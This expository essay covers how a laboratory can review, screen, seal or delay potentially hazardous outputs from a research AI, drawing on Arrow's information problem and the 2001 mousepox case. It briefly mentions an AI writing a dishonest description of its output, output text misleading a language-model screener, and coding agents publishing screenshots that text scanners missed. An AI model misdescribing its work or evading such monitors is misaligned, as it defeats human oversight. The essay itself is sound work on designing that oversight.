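A reviewer could decide whether to release an AI's output without reading it, using a description such as its topic and the type of result. In the same way, Arrow's buyer can judge information by the average value of similar information in the past. Arrow warned that this leads to poor purchases when items vary in value, and for the same reason the reviewer would block some harmless outputs and release some dangerous ones. If the AI writes the description, she also has to trust that the description is honest.

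It is safer to review the question before the AI starts work, because no dangerous answer exists yet. Lewis and colleagues similarly advise scientists to consider possible hazards before doing an experiment. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse numbers reported that an altered mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Others feared that a similar change might help smallpox escape its vaccine. Another group at the same institution said that the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the work. If they were right, a review of the plan could have prevented the experiment. But some research produces surprises, so a laboratory still needs a way to check results.

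*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* points out that scientific incentives discourage researchers from seeking early advice. A laboratory that runs its own research AI can partly avoid this problem by requiring the review before the AI runs.

A program can screen an output without showing it to a person, for example by looking for passwords or rejecting any answer longer than a permitted length. This screening works only for things that its designers can define and the program can detect. For example, scanners that read only text missed the screenshots that coding agents had published. A language model can make broader judgements, but text in the output might mislead it, and its operators have to delete whatever is kept in its logs and memory.

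Somebody must then decide what to do with the outputs that the machine flags. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 reports, ten of them dangerous, and the machine flags nine of the dangerous ones along with 50 that are harmless and useful. The tenth dangerous report goes out whatever happens to the flagged ones. If a person reads everything the machine flagged, she reads 59 reports instead of 1,000, but she learns nine dangerous findings. If the laboratory erases all 59 unread, nobody learns those findings, but the laboratory also loses the 50 useful reports.

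A laboratory can also limit the damage by choosing carefully who reviews a report. A virologist can judge whether a report about a virus is dangerous, but she is also one of the people best able to misuse it. Somebody with no training is less likely to misuse it but can't judge it. Showing different parts to different reviewers limits what each of them learns, but they may then miss a danger that appears only when the parts are read together.

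Delay may help when the laboratory knows roughly what an unread output is about. If the AI has been looking for flaws in a program that the firm will replace in six months, its report will probably do much less harm after the replacement. If nobody knows what the report contains, the laboratory can't tell which defence to wait for and learns little by waiting. The report might also contain a warning that people need now. A laboratory that seals a report should therefore decide in advance who will open it and when.
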